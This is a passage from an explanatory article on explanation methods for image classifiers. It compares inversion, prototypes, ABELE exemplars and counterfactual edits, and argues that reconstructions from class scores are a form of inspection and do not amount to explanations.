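| Access to the model | The code and gradients | The unit's response and gradients | Labels, obtained by queries | Class probabilities, and gradients to train the generator |
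| Source of the prior | Usually simple rules about images | Simple rules or a trained generator | An autoencoder trained on similar images | A diffusion model trained with the classifier's output |
| Scope | The code of one image | The unit's response in general | One decision | Directions shared by many images and applied to one at a time |
| Output | Several images with nearly the same code | One or more images with a high response | Exemplars, counter-exemplars and a saliency map | Edited versions of an image |
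| Test of success | Distance between the codes | Strength of the response, or people's predictions | Agreement between the tree and the classifier, and stability | Change in the class probability, and image quality |

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* similarly describes prototypes as useful for inspecting a model and counterfactual images as more useful to the people who receive the model's decisions. Someone whose scan a classifier has labelled as cancer wants to know what would have led to a different label, which a typical picture of the "cancer" class does not show.

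### Is a reconstruction from the class scores an explanation?

The two aims are closest at the layer of class scores, because the highest score determines the label. An image rebuilt from all 1,000 of AlexNet's scores is in one respect a stricter match than an ABELE exemplar, which only has to satisfy a rule for the same label. If a set of exemplars can help explain a decision, it seems arbitrary to say that a set of reconstructions can't.

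Reconstructions also convey information that a heatmap cannot. When the rebuilt image shows three overlapping flamingos instead of one and still receives nearly the same scores, a viewer learns that this particular decision did not require a single, correctly assembled bird, which may be surprising.

A feature can vary between reconstructions and still affect the classifier's decision. For example, a classifier that adds two pixel values gives (3, 1) and (2, 2) the same score. Both pixels differ between the two images, yet changing either one alone would change the score. Reconstructions therefore show which combinations of feature values the classifier treats alike, but not which individual features it ignores.

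Reconstructions also don't show what would lead to a different outcome. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 3 points for a beak and 1 point for grass, and labels it "bird" if the total exceeds 2.5. A photograph with both gets 4 points, and a perfect reconstruction from that score also shows both. It doesn't show that the label would survive without the grass (3 points) but not without the beak (1 point). A counter-exemplar without the beak would show that the label depends on the beak, provided that nothing else in the image had changed.

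A third difficulty is that the reconstruction depends on the scores of all the classes, including very unlikely ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that most of the recoverable detail came from the 995 lowest-scoring classes, not the top five. Much of what a viewer sees in the reconstruction may therefore have little to do with why the network assigned this label.

A reconstruction does not meet the survey's definition of an explanation. It is not a proxy for the classifier, because it gives no rule for predicting the label of another image. Guidotti and colleagues cite the scrambled images that Mahendran and Vedaldi found as an example of the artefacts that explanations should avoid, because a network would almost never receive such images in normal use.

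The objections are stronger if an explanation has to give the reason for a decision. A reconstruction from the class scores is better described as a form of inspection, since it shows part of what the scores preserve and some of the changes that leave them nearly the same. ABELE also provides counter-exemplars, which are images the classifier assigns to a different class, but these often differ from the original in several ways at once, so they do not isolate a reason either.

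Inversion could also supply a contrast. A researcher could swap the two highest scores in the target, start the search from the original photograph instead of noise, and penalise unnecessary changes. The result would show one way to reverse the decision. The search would use the classifier's own gradients and no trained generator, but it would need a prior strong enough to prevent an invisible adversarial change. To find out which visible changes the decision depends on, the researcher would still have to make each one separately in the photograph.
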